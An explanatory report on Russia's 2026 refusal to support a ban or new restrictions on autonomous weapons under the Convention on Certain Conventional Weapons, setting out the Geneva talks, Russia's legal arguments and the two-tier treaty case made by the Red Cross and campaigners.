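# Russia's refusal to support an immediate ban on autonomous weapons

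## Autonomous weapons and the convention under which they are discussed

Russia opposes an immediate international ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, stated this position on 19 October 2026 in an interview with the Russian news agency Interfax (*Олег Постников*, 2026). He added that Moscow sees no convincing grounds for any further restrictions. A month later, at a conference in Geneva, Russia refused a mandate to "negotiate" rules, and the participating states settled for two more years of talks on a text without deciding its legal force.

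The conference took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the Convention, or CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Diplomats there call the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, although they disagree on whether the name should include "lethal".

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Many weapons carry out part of an attack without human help, but most of them are not autonomous, because a person still picks the target. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself. Drones of much the same design can be autonomous or not.

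A person directs a remotely piloted drone throughout. The pilot watches the camera feed, decides which vehicle or building to hit and releases the weapon. Software may keep the aircraft level and draw a box around things that look like tanks, but the drone does not attack until the pilot acts.

The operator of a homing drone finds a tank on the screen and locks the drone on to it. Software then tracks the image and steers, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the radio link. Although the last stretch of the flight is automatic, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose that tank while looking at it.

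A drone that searches for its own targets is an autonomous weapon. Its operator sets an area, a time limit and a target profile, such as the shape of an armoured vehicle or the signal of a certain radar, and launches it. The drone compares what its sensors detect with the profile and attacks when the two match. The operator has chosen the type of target but not which one the drone attacks, when it attacks or who is nearby at the time, and may learn these details only afterwards.

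The difference between homing and searching is small. A homing drone that loses its tank behind trees and fixes on a different vehicle has selected a target, even if its designers did not intend it to. The difference can also lie entirely in software, which makes it hard to establish from wreckage or video. In an early case with this problem, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that UN investigators in Libya found it likely but not certain that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopter had tracked and targeted fleeing fighters by itself. The evidence was still patchy five years later. Reuters' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) mentions "semi-autonomous" weapons with AI assistance in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*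 (2026) said fully independent strikes had happened in a few instances, but without any widespread rollout.

Descriptions of autonomous weapons usually mention artificial intelligence. Interfax's news item on the Postnikov interview, *Россия не поддерживает немедленный запрет на автономное оружие* (2026), defined them as systems in which AI lets a machine choose and hit targets without human involvement. A weapon does not strictly need AI to do this. For example, one that attacks any radar transmitting on a given frequency needs only a receiver and a simple rule.

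International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers all these drones, as Russia agrees. Three of its rules come up constantly. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions applies before and during an attack. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

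These duties fall on people and states, since a machine has no legal obligations. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can weigh the risk to civilians visible near a target. A commander who launches a drone that searches for its own targets has to make that judgement in advance, for every target it might find within its area and time limit. The dispute over "human judgement and control" is about how far in advance this judgement can be made and how closely someone must supervise the weapon afterwards. Draft texts in Geneva call for "context-appropriate" judgement and control, which leaves most of the dispute unresolved.

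### How the Convention works

The Convention deals with weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes its two parts, a framework treaty and a set of protocols. The framework treaty contains general provisions, such as how to join and how to add new rules. The rules on weapons are in the five protocols, which are separate binding agreements that each cover one kind of weapon. The membership figures below come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* and date from March 2025.

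| Protocol | Subject | Main rule | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Bans use | 121 |
| II (as amended in 1996) | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | Bans some mines, restricts where and how states may use others | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | Bans attacks on civilians with them | 117 |
| IV | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Bans use and transfer | 111 |
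| V | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | Requires clearance, record-keeping and protection of civilians | 99 |

States adopted the laser protocol in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon, so the Convention has a precedent for acting early. The most recent protocol dates from 2003.

Any party to the Convention may propose a new protocol. According to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, all parties must agree to add a protocol, but a state has to join only two of the protocols. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore let it be adopted and decline to join, which leaves its own forces free and lets other states proceed. It can also object to the text, which prevents the protocol from being added to the Convention for any state.

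The parties meet every year. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, which makes the main decisions; the seventh opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. A Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) does the drafting on autonomous weapons and meets for ten days a year. Every party, non-member states, international organisations and campaign groups can take part, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the talks. The group cannot create law. It reports to the Review Conference, where the parties consider the report along with any proposals for new protocols.

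All these bodies work by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), written by two UN disarmament officials, describes consensus as the absence of a formal objection. This is less than unanimity, because a state can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text pass. But one formal objection can block the text, however many states favour it. When three states objected to the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, some delegations wanted to treat the overwhelming support for it as consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that they could not. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, can vote. In its 2025 session it voted on 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted, but its resolutions do not bind states.

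The consensus rule also applies to procedure, which gives an unwilling state considerable scope to obstruct. At the 2025 conference on the amended mines protocol, the United Nations record shows, the parties did not take up the agenda or the rules of procedure because they lacked consensus on either. The Convention's annual meeting that November lasted one day and had no general debate. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), no regional group had been able to find a chair for weeks, and the group that eventually did made the shorter format a condition. The *CCW Report* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings, links the shortage of volunteers to earlier sessions at which some states had used procedural objections to prevent substantive debate.

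States tolerate the consensus rule partly because of who attends. Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and Ukraine all belong to the Convention, and all took part in the 2025 meeting. Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with bringing in militarily significant states but also blame it for the slow progress. They add that in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body with the same rule, when one delegation objects, others that share its view can stay silent. A single public objection is therefore weak evidence that only one state objects.

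### The talks from 2014 to 2023

States began with three informal meetings, one a year from 2014. The expert group took over in 2017, and its first report stated that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any future autonomous ones. That has stayed common ground. The following year's report listed what states thought should come next, and Digital Watch gives four options:

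- a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations
- a political declaration of principles, such as the need for human control
- further discussion of human-machine interaction and of how existing law applies
- no further legal measures, because existing law is sufficient

Postnikov's 2026 statement that there are no convincing grounds for more restrictions is a version of the last option, and the list has hardly changed since.

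In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law continues to apply and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Governments with opposite views on a treaty could accept them because the principles leave open how much control a person must have over a weapon and create no new obligation.

The expert group was then supposed to recommend a way forward to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but it could not agree on conclusions. According to Kahn, several states, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel, opposed any legally binding restrictions, and the conference ended with a decision to continue talks without a stated goal. The American representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out. Campaigners called the outcome a failure and began to discuss taking the issue to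 another forum.

Two years later the parties gave the expert group a more specific task. According to the United Nations report, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, preferably finishing before the end of 2025. "Elements" are the contents of a possible agreement, not a draft of one. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, and "without prejudging its nature" leaves that choice open. The wording is a compromise in which supporters of a treaty got a reference to the Convention's existing protocols as an example to take into account, and their opponents kept the consensus rule.

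Under this mandate the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that changed from session to session. By November 2024 the draft contained a description of the weapons and a prohibition on using any that operate without context-appropriate human judgement and control. The group adopted its final report in September 2026, which included a first agreed working definition.

### A ban, a treaty, a mandate and a non-binding text

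News reports often treat a "ban" and "legally binding restrictions" as the same thing. Kahn, for example, uses both terms for much the same demand. A government can accept one and refuse the other, so it helps to distinguish them.

A ban forbids a type of weapon outright. The laser protocol comes close to this. States that have joined it may not, in any circumstances, transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness or use them against anyone. A comparable ban on autonomous weapons would rule out the searching drone whether it was looking for warships in an empty stretch of sea or for people in a town.

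A treaty with prohibitions and restrictions would treat those two missions differently. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. One tier prohibits some autonomous weapons, for instance those that nobody can use in line with humanitarian law. The other permits the rest under conditions, such as limits on the types of target, the area and the length of the operation. The amended mines protocol already has this structure. It bans anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and allows certain others only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas. Most of the Convention's 128 parties wanted to start work on a two-tier agreement in November 2026, Reuters reported. Postnikov's remark about further restrictions covers such an agreement, whereas his phrase about an "immediate ban" does not. The remark about restrictions is therefore the more consequential of the two, although Interfax's headline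 mentions only the ban.

A mandate, which comes before any treaty, is the agreed wording that sets out what a body will work on and by when. It does not commit any state to the result. Under the Convention, a state that accepts a mandate to negotiate can still object to the finished text, or decline to join if it passes. States still fight over the verbs in a mandate because they signal what the work is for. "Negotiate" implies a text for states to adopt, while work to "consider" or "elaborate" can go on indefinitely. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for the newsletter of a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" during the last night of the November conference.

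Non-binding texts include political declarations, guidelines, the 2019 principles and the expert group's reports. Ignoring one does not in itself break a treaty, but a state that does so may well break the humanitarian law that the text restates, which binds it anyway. Ebo and Prizeman point out that negotiators often reuse wording that has passed by consensus as "agreed language", without reopening it, so a definition in a non-binding report may still end up in a treaty years later.

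States have two years to propose rules, and the November decision leaves open whether those rules will be legally binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

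## What Russia said in October 2026 and the case it makes

Postnikov spoke to Interfax four weeks before the Review Conference opened and, according to the headline, warned against painting too dark a picture of military AI. The interviewer asked about both autonomous weapons and military AI in general, so the meaning of each remark depends on which of the two he was discussing.

### The interview

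Postnikov told the interviewer that Russia, like the overwhelming majority of states, considers international law fully applicable to lethal autonomous weapons. He said that law already contains a wide range of restrictions that make warfare more humane, and that "to date" Russia sees no convincing grounds for adding to them. He praised the expert group's September report, saying that states had adopted it by consensus, that it took full account of Russia's priorities, and that it contained the first working definition of the weapons and recommendations on the law, human control and reducing risk. He wanted the dialogue to continue under the Convention throughout its next review cycle, from 2027 to 2031.

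The second question was which measures Russia considers most effective for regulating military AI, and Postnikov named none. He said that the subject is fairly new, and that before states can sensibly discuss more regulation they have to analyse existing law, reach common understandings about how armies use the technology, and agree on terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself. "In this connection", he said, Russia does not support the "radically minded states" that want to ban lethal autonomous weapons immediately. He added that, as a rule, the countries that favour this approach have no serious work of their own in the field. He also criticised the Western concept of "responsible" military AI.

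The interviewer then asked whether Moscow shared the fears of American technology companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft, which have warned that AI could escape human control. Postnikov said that nobody should ignore the risks of weapons with AI, but that effective means of containing them already exist. The main one, he said, is for every state to comply with international law in good faith.

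He also told Interfax that the US position had changed considerably. He said Washington now opposes discussing military AI at the UN and categorically rejects any limits on the weapons, and that the expert group is almost the only international format in which it still seems interested.

### The ban and the restrictions

Postnikov made the two statements that were reported in the news in separate answers, and he gave a different reason for each. He opposed an immediate ban because, he said, states have not done the preparatory work. By that reasoning, Russia could accept a ban, or something milder, once the work was complete. He opposed additional restrictions because, he said, existing law is sufficient. By that reasoning, preparatory work would justify new restrictions only if it found a gap in the law.

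The second statement is also much broader, because it rules out even the milder two-tier agreement for now. It does not seem to rule out non-binding texts, since he praised a report that contains recommendations.

Most coverage that day led with the ban, as Interfax's headline did. The Russian business daily Kommersant announced that Russia had not supported a ban on weapons with AI. Its short report quoted Postnikov's sentence about the wide range of restrictions in international law but left out the next one, in which he said that Russia saw no grounds for more. The state broadcaster RT merged the two claims and reported that he saw no grounds for an immediate ban. In English, the headline of Kitson (2026), *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*, mentioned only a ban, but the text reported that Postnikov considered new restrictions unnecessary. People who read only the headlines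 would have learned that Russia had turned down the most drastic proposal in Geneva, but not that it had also turned down the milder one.

### Existing law and the people it binds

Postnikov's answers summarize a case Russia has made at greater length in writing. The fullest recent version is a position paper on military AI that the Russian Federation (2026) wrote in June for UN consultations. Much of it matches the interview almost word for word.

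Russia starts from the shared view that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, and stresses that this law binds people, not machines. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia placed responsibility for using an autonomous weapon on the official who gives it a mission and orders its use. Russia said this official must know how the weapon works and decide whether using it is advisable, and that developers and manufacturers are also responsible for their decisions.

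For the searching drone, this means that a commander who cannot judge what it will do to civilians in a town may not launch it there. Existing law already forbids that launch, however sophisticated the drone, so a treaty would only repeat the prohibition. If the commander can make the judgement, because the drone is looking for warships in an empty stretch of sea, Russia sees no reason to forbid the launch.

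For weapons that might be impossible to use lawfully anywhere, Russia points to Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review takes place before the weapon reaches the battlefield, and it applies to technologies that the treaty's drafters could not have imagined. In a March 2019 working paper, Russia told the expert group that it checks weapons for compliance with Article 36 at every stage of development and again during service.

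Article 36 does not say how a state should conduct the review or require it to disclose the result. Russia sees this as an advantage, and in the June paper it called the arrangement "flexible and effective" because states differ in technology and circumstances. It is willing to exchange good practice voluntarily but has repeatedly opposed a common mandatory procedure. Because disclosure is not required, other governments have to take a state's word that its weapons passed, which is a difficulty for Russia's argument because it relies on good faith.

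Russia puts the burden of proof on the states that want new rules. If existing law already covers autonomous weapons, those states must identify something harmful that the law permits. This is a reasonable demand, and supporters of a treaty have to meet it. But in six papers between April 2018 and June 2026, Russia never described the kind of evidence, such as a type of incident or a failed review, that it would count as a convincing reason for new rules.

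### The benefits Russia expects

Russia also argues that a ban could harm civilians. Its 2019 paper says autonomous weapons could be used to destroy military facilities, eliminate terrorist groups, and protect civilians, nuclear power plants, dams and bridges. In Russia's view, such weapons could make fewer errors than a human operator and aim more accurately, so fewer strikes would hit civilians by accident. The June paper adds that machines can replace soldiers in dangerous areas. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) compares the move to autonomous weapons with the move from unguided to guided bombs, which can hit the same target with less risk to people nearby.

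A guided bomb is more accurate than an unguided one, but a person still chooses its target. The comparison therefore supports better guidance but not letting a machine choose the target. Russia cites no trials or casualty figures for weapons that choose their own targets.

Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by human operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state and, unusually, their moral, religious and ethical attitudes. It has repeatedly cited these attitudes in papers from 2019 to 2025. Russia does not say how a weapon would remove the danger that an operator's prejudice can pose to civilians without also removing the conscience that can save them.

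### Agreeing on terms first

Postnikov's demand that states define their terms before writing rules can serve as a delaying tactic, but it also matters because the definition decides which weapons a treaty covers. In 2018 Russia objected to defining autonomous weapons only by their ability to identify a target and order a strike, because that definition would cover highly automated systems that armies already use. It argued that these systems work well, often better than people, and that states should keep them. A government might accept restrictions on future robots but refuse to give up a simple radar-seeking weapon.

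Russia's own definition is much narrower. In its 2024 submission, it described a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator. A state could class a drone that crashes into its target and explodes as ordnance, and so leave it out. It could also count an operator's setting the area and target profile as involvement. The searching drone may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on how one reads these words.

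Postnikov also wants states to define "artificial intelligence", an even broader term. The June paper includes it in a "basic language" that states must agree on before discussing restrictions or prohibitions. Since an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, states could write rules for autonomous weapons without defining AI. The demand makes more sense for military AI as a whole, which the interviewer had asked about, but Postnikov used it to explain why Russia opposes a ban on autonomous weapons.

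### Control on each state's own terms

Russia accepts that people must keep control over autonomous weapons. In its submissions to the Secretary-General, it calls human control an important constraint and says that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" must be able to intervene, change how the weapon operates and switch it off. Read literally, that wording would allow another automated system to do this instead of a person.

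Russia says that each state should decide the forms and methods of human control, and that control does not have to be direct. The methods it suggests include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, as well as realistic testing and trained operators. Supporters of the two-tier approach want to make several of these limits compulsory. The two sides therefore agree on much of what keeps a searching drone in check, but disagree about whether a state should have an obligation to other states to apply it. Russia's list also includes controls on the production of components and on their disposal. These may be sensible, but a state that adopted only those controls could claim to maintain human control without supervising a single attack.

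Russia objects strongly to common standards of control. In a 2025 submission to the Secretary-General on military AI, it said that bringing the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into the discussion was inappropriate. The phrase was already in the expert group's draft. Russia also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", arguing that such categories have no general relation to law and only politicise the talks. It repeated most of this in the June 2026 paper and also opposed bringing ethics and human rights law into the discussion.

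The objection is hard to reconcile with the rest of that paper, in which Russia lists reliability as an advantage of military AI and greater reliability as a way to keep human control. The most charitable explanation is that Russia thinks a state's own engineers should aim for reliability, but that other governments should not use it as a standard to judge that state's weapons.

These objections help to explain why Postnikov liked the September report so much. According to the news site Lenta.ru, The Washington Post reported that Russia and the United States had got several provisions on human control removed from the document in Geneva. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, citing the same article, said delegates had deleted requirements that AI systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a duty to consider ethical norms, and a condition that a person check targets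 chosen by algorithms before an attack. The newspaper added that other outlets traced the account to the director of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, so it may come from one side of the dispute. But Russia had rejected the words "predictable" and "reliable" a year earlier, and the deleted duty concerns ethics, which it had opposed in June.

### Defence interests and who writes the rules

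Postnikov insisted that talks on military AI must respect the legitimate defence interests of all states, and called restrictions that hinder lawful innovation unacceptable. Interfax reported these remarks in a separate news item. They reflect Russia's long-held view that the Convention is a forum for balancing humanitarian concerns against defence. Russia also fears that a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict civilian robotics and AI, which use much of the same technology. In the June paper, it added that developing countries should have equal access to AI without discriminatory export controls.

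His remark that supporters of a ban mostly have no serious programmes follows the same reasoning. A state without such a programme has nothing to give up under a ban, which would weaken its better-armed rivals. This does not show that supporters of a ban are wrong, and a state with a large programme also has its own reason to find the existing law sufficient.

Postnikov also said that the concept of "responsible" military AI rests on subjective criteria without general agreement, and that its purpose is to secure the lead of a narrow group of Western countries. The June paper adds that international law has no recognised category of responsible use, and that the concept leaves open who decides whether a state's use is responsible, and by what criteria. Russia expects Western governments to decide, keeping full freedom of action for themselves while holding back technology in "undesirable"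 countries.

The question of who decides is a good one to ask of any vague standard, but it does not justify refusing every new rule. States could avoid the problem by adopting a precise rule that applied equally to Western armies, such as a prohibition on certain target types, but Russia objects to that as well.

Russia's choice of forums reflects the same distrust. Postnikov named two: the expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN member states can debate and make recommendations. In June Russia praised the expert group because the countries developing the technology take part in it. It opposed moving talks on military AI to the Conference on Disarmament, which has long failed to make progress, or to a new UN working group, which would cost money that the UN does not have. It called summits on responsible military AI "destructive" because a small group of states prepares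 standards there for everyone else. It said campaign groups and other non-governmental participants should have only an advisory role. In September Russia's UN mission also warned against using the Security Council, because it expected the Western members to impose their own approach to AI there, the legal news agency RAPSI reported.

Neither of the forums Russia prefers can impose anything on it, because the expert group needs its consent and the Commission can only make recommendations. Russia would reply that an agreement without the main military powers would not restrain the weapons that matter, and that requiring consensus keeps those powers in the talks.

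### Vorontsov's statement on the opening day

On 16 November, as the Review Conference opened in Geneva, Konstantin Vorontsov, the deputy director of Postnikov's department, restated the position to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He said that "at the moment" Russia does not share the view that the time has come to add restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons to existing law. In his account, the existing rules apply in full and do not need modernising or adapting.

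He did not mention an immediate ban or radical states. News outlets therefore put the broader claim in their headlines, including RT, which had written only about a ban in October. Reuters reported the same day that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding agreement and argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

Vorontsov went further than Postnikov on what should happen next. He hoped the parties would agree on a "balanced" mandate for the expert group that reflected every party's position. Russia's position was that no new restrictions were necessary, so a mandate that reflected it could hardly tell the group to negotiate them. He also proposed concentrating on the issues that earlier discussions had left unresolved, which would have meant more of the same work. The dispute over the word "negotiate" at the end of the week was predictable from his statement on Monday.

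### How old the position is

Little of this was new. Russia attended the first informal meeting in May 2014, and Eremenko (2014), who covered it for The Moscow Times, recalled that Dmitry Rogozin, an envoy of President Putin, had said Russia wanted lethal robots and was researching them. Since then, Russian delegations have treated the weapons as both a diplomatic problem and a military opportunity.

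Russia's main argument was at first that the weapons did not exist. In a paper quoted by Defense One (2017), Russia called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion and said it was no argument for preventive bans. Its April 2018 paper complained of speculative debates "divorced from reality". That August, The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018) relayed a report, citing Foreign Ministry sources, that Russia would oppose a ban wanted by 26 countries at the next session in Geneva.

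Russia stated its position most bluntly in 2021, before the Sixth Review Conference. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), submitted that September, calls existing regulation sufficient. Russia opposed developing a legally binding instrument in the group and opposed a moratorium on developing and using the weapons. It wanted discussions to continue under a "discussion mandate". That December the conference settled on open-ended talks, which was close to what Russia had asked for, though other states had also resisted binding rules. A few days later, *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots*, a partisan comment from the Russian institute Russtrat, acknowledged that other states might push through new protocols without Russia and a dozen other powers, but predicted that these would be worthless.

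Russia put more emphasis on the law in 2022. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a catalogue by the UN's disarmament research institute, includes a 2022 Russian working paper on how international law applies to autonomous weapons. The Russian armed forces also adopted a concept that year for developing and using weapons with AI. Russia later cited the concept to the UN Secretary-General as evidence that it respects the law.

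In its 2024 submission, Russia welcomed the expert group's 2023 mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, calling it a "new discussion mandate". This description leaves out the task of formulating elements, which supporters of a treaty had fought for, but it is consistent with the mandate's wording on the nature of the instrument. At the annual meeting in November 2024, the Russian Federation (2024) praised the Convention for its ability to respond to humanitarian threats and adapt to changes in warfare. Russia has always preferred the Convention to other forums but has opposed using it to adopt new rules on these weapons.

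The wording of its opposition has varied from year to year.

| Date | Document or speaker | What Russia opposed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Working paper | Treating existing highly automated systems as a category that needs immediate restrictions and bans |
| September 2021 | Working paper | A binding instrument, a moratorium, and talks on rules of conduct |
| 2024 | Submission on autonomous weapons | Immediate restrictions and bans, and talks on "rules of behaviour" |
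| 2025 | Submission on military AI | Any new restrictions and bans on weapons with AI |
| October 2026 | Postnikov | An immediate ban, and any additional restrictions |
| November 2026 | Vorontsov | Restrictions or prohibitions in addition to existing law |

The change in wording from "immediate" in 2024 to "any new" in 2025 probably does not mark a hardening of Russia's position, since the 2021 paper had already rejected every binding instrument, including binding restrictions. The two later submissions also had different subjects. Postnikov's broader claim is best read as a plain statement of the old position, and the narrower one about an immediate ban as a milder version of it. Recent statements include qualifiers such as "as of now" and "at the moment", which leave Russia room to change its mind without committing it to do so.

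Several of Russia's supporting arguments have hardly changed since 2018 or 2019. Russia has consistently said that the law needs no adaptation, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that Article 36 reviews do not need a common procedure. It has also warned against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" according to political preference. Russia could raise this last objection against any two-tier agreement, even one with purely legal criteria.

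Other arguments have changed a good deal. Russia no longer claims that the weapons do not exist. In 2019 it wrote that "potential" autonomous weapons could be more effective than a human operator. In its 2024 submission it repeated the claim without "potential" and called it common knowledge. This removed one reason for waiting, because states would no longer be legislating for weapons that did not exist, but Russia's conclusion stayed the same.

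In 2018 and 2019, Russia opposed any discussion of drones in the expert group, arguing that they were merely highly automated. It dropped this objection in later submissions, although the narrow definition would still exclude many drones.

Russia objected to more terms as the draft text grew. In 2018 it doubted that anyone could measure "significant" human control. By 2021 it rejected "meaningful human control", and by 2025 it also rejected "context-appropriate" control and predictability. Yet in the 2021 paper Russia had written, in words treaty supporters could use almost unchanged, that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make autonomous weapons more predictable and so help them comply with humanitarian law.

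Russia's attack on "responsible use" is more recent. It does not appear in the 2021 or 2024 papers, but it is prominent in the 2025 submission, the June 2026 paper and the interview. The Disarmament Commission is also prominent in all three. In 2024 Russia called it counterproductive to move the subject of autonomous weapons to any other forum, "including the UN". In 2025 it welcomed discussion in the Commission of aspects of military AI that other bodies do not cover, but it still wanted autonomous weapons to stay with the expert group.

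The largest change came in September 2026, when Russia joined the consensus on a working definition. It had told the expert group since 2018 that the lack of one hindered progress. Six weeks after the agreement, Postnikov listed the definition among the report's achievements but did not suggest that it brought rules any closer.

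## The case for a treaty and the states that want one

Postnikov did not say which states he considers "radically minded", only that they want an immediate ban and mostly have no serious work of their own in the field. The most likely candidates are the governments that have led the push for rules at the UN. According to the UN voting record, the main sponsors of the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Panama did not sponsor it but had helped write a draft treaty two years earlier.

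The remark about serious work fits Costa Rica, which has no army, but it fits Pakistan poorly, which also wants new rules and has nuclear weapons and large armed forces. The remark about an immediate ban does not match what the treaty's leading supporters now propose.

### Negotiations on a two-tier treaty

In 2018, 26 countries, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Panama, wanted a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, over which people have no meaningful control. The leading supporters of a ban have since moved to the two-tier approach. Panama and a group of mainly Latin American states drafted a proposed sixth protocol to the Convention that would prohibit weapons without meaningful human control and regulate the others. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that by the start of 2024 more than 100 countries regarded a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions as necessary, urgent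 and achievable.

In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the group's rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument within the Convention. A year later Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries, and the African Group took the same view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The text would prohibit only some autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on it would still let a navy send a drone to hunt warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea.

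These states want to open negotiations at once. Postnikov's phrase "immediate ban" reflects that urgency, but they are not asking for a ban. Some campaigners are no clearer than he is. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, calls for law "prohibiting autonomous weapons" and, a few paragraphs later, for an instrument "prohibiting and regulating" them.

### The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots

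The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting humanitarian law, has held the same position since 2021. It recommends that states adopt binding rules that would:

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people
- restrict all other autonomous weapons

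The restrictions would limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, area and scale of an operation. They would also limit the situations in which armies may use the weapons, for example to places without civilians, and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Under the first prohibition, a commander who launches a drone that searches for targets has to know what will trigger an attack and what the attack is likely to do. A drone whose software kept changing the criteria for a target after launch would probably be prohibited, even if it had performed well in trials.

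The second prohibition would rule out any drone with human beings as its target profile, whether its operator sent it over a town or a trench. "Designed or used" also covers a drone built to find vehicles if its operator sets it to find people. But the prohibition depends on what the weapon is set to find, so a drone that targets tanks would remain lawful under the restrictions, although it may well kill the crew.

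The Red Cross and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly called for new law in October 2023, and Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots). In August 2026, with no negotiations under way, they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In a video message to the November conference, Guterres again asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

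Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that cannot be under meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. Its name suggests abolition, which may explain some of the talk of a ban. Its position is close to that of the Red Cross, although the Red Cross does not use "meaningful human control" as the test in its first prohibition. Russia had rejected that standard by 2021.

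Stop Killer Robots is less patient than the Red Cross about procedure. Its August briefing for governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), called for a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument within one year. The campaign said that more discussion to reach greater consensus was not enough. It considered the choice of forum less important than starting negotiations, and wanted willing states to go ahead if others refused.

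The same briefing criticised the expert group's text because states had not dealt with weapons that target people. Supporters of a treaty had accepted the text as a basis for negotiations, and the campaign wanted to add a ban on these weapons during the talks. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want more than the text contains, but even they do not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

### The moral objection

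Many supporters think it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies, however well it decides. Egypt argued in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The committee also heard that an algorithm could never determine what is ethical, even if it might determine what is legal. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that humans must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions.

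Soldiers sometimes hold their fire when an enemy is washing, running away or looks about sixteen, even though the law usually permits the shot. With a drone that searches for people matching a target profile, the operator chooses a category of people, perhaps hours before the strike, and nobody decides whether the particular person it finds should die. Campaigners call the treatment of people as patterns in sensor data "digital dehumanisation".

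This objection would apply even to a drone that never hit a civilian, so Russia's claim that autonomous weapons may make fewer errors does not answer it. Russia counts the operator's moral attitudes as a possible source of harm, but many treaty supporters see the operator's conscience as a main reason to keep a person involved in the decision.

One difficulty is that armies already kill people whom nobody has looked at, as when a gunner shells a wood without knowing who is in it. Supporters can reply that somebody chose to shell that wood at that time, while the operator of a searching drone leaves the place and time of each attack to the machine. Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison, since the victim sets them off, and most states have banned them. But states banned mines largely because they harmed civilians, often years after a war had ended. The precedent shows that states will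 give up a weapon that kills without a human decision, but not that they will do so to protect the enemy soldier's dignity.

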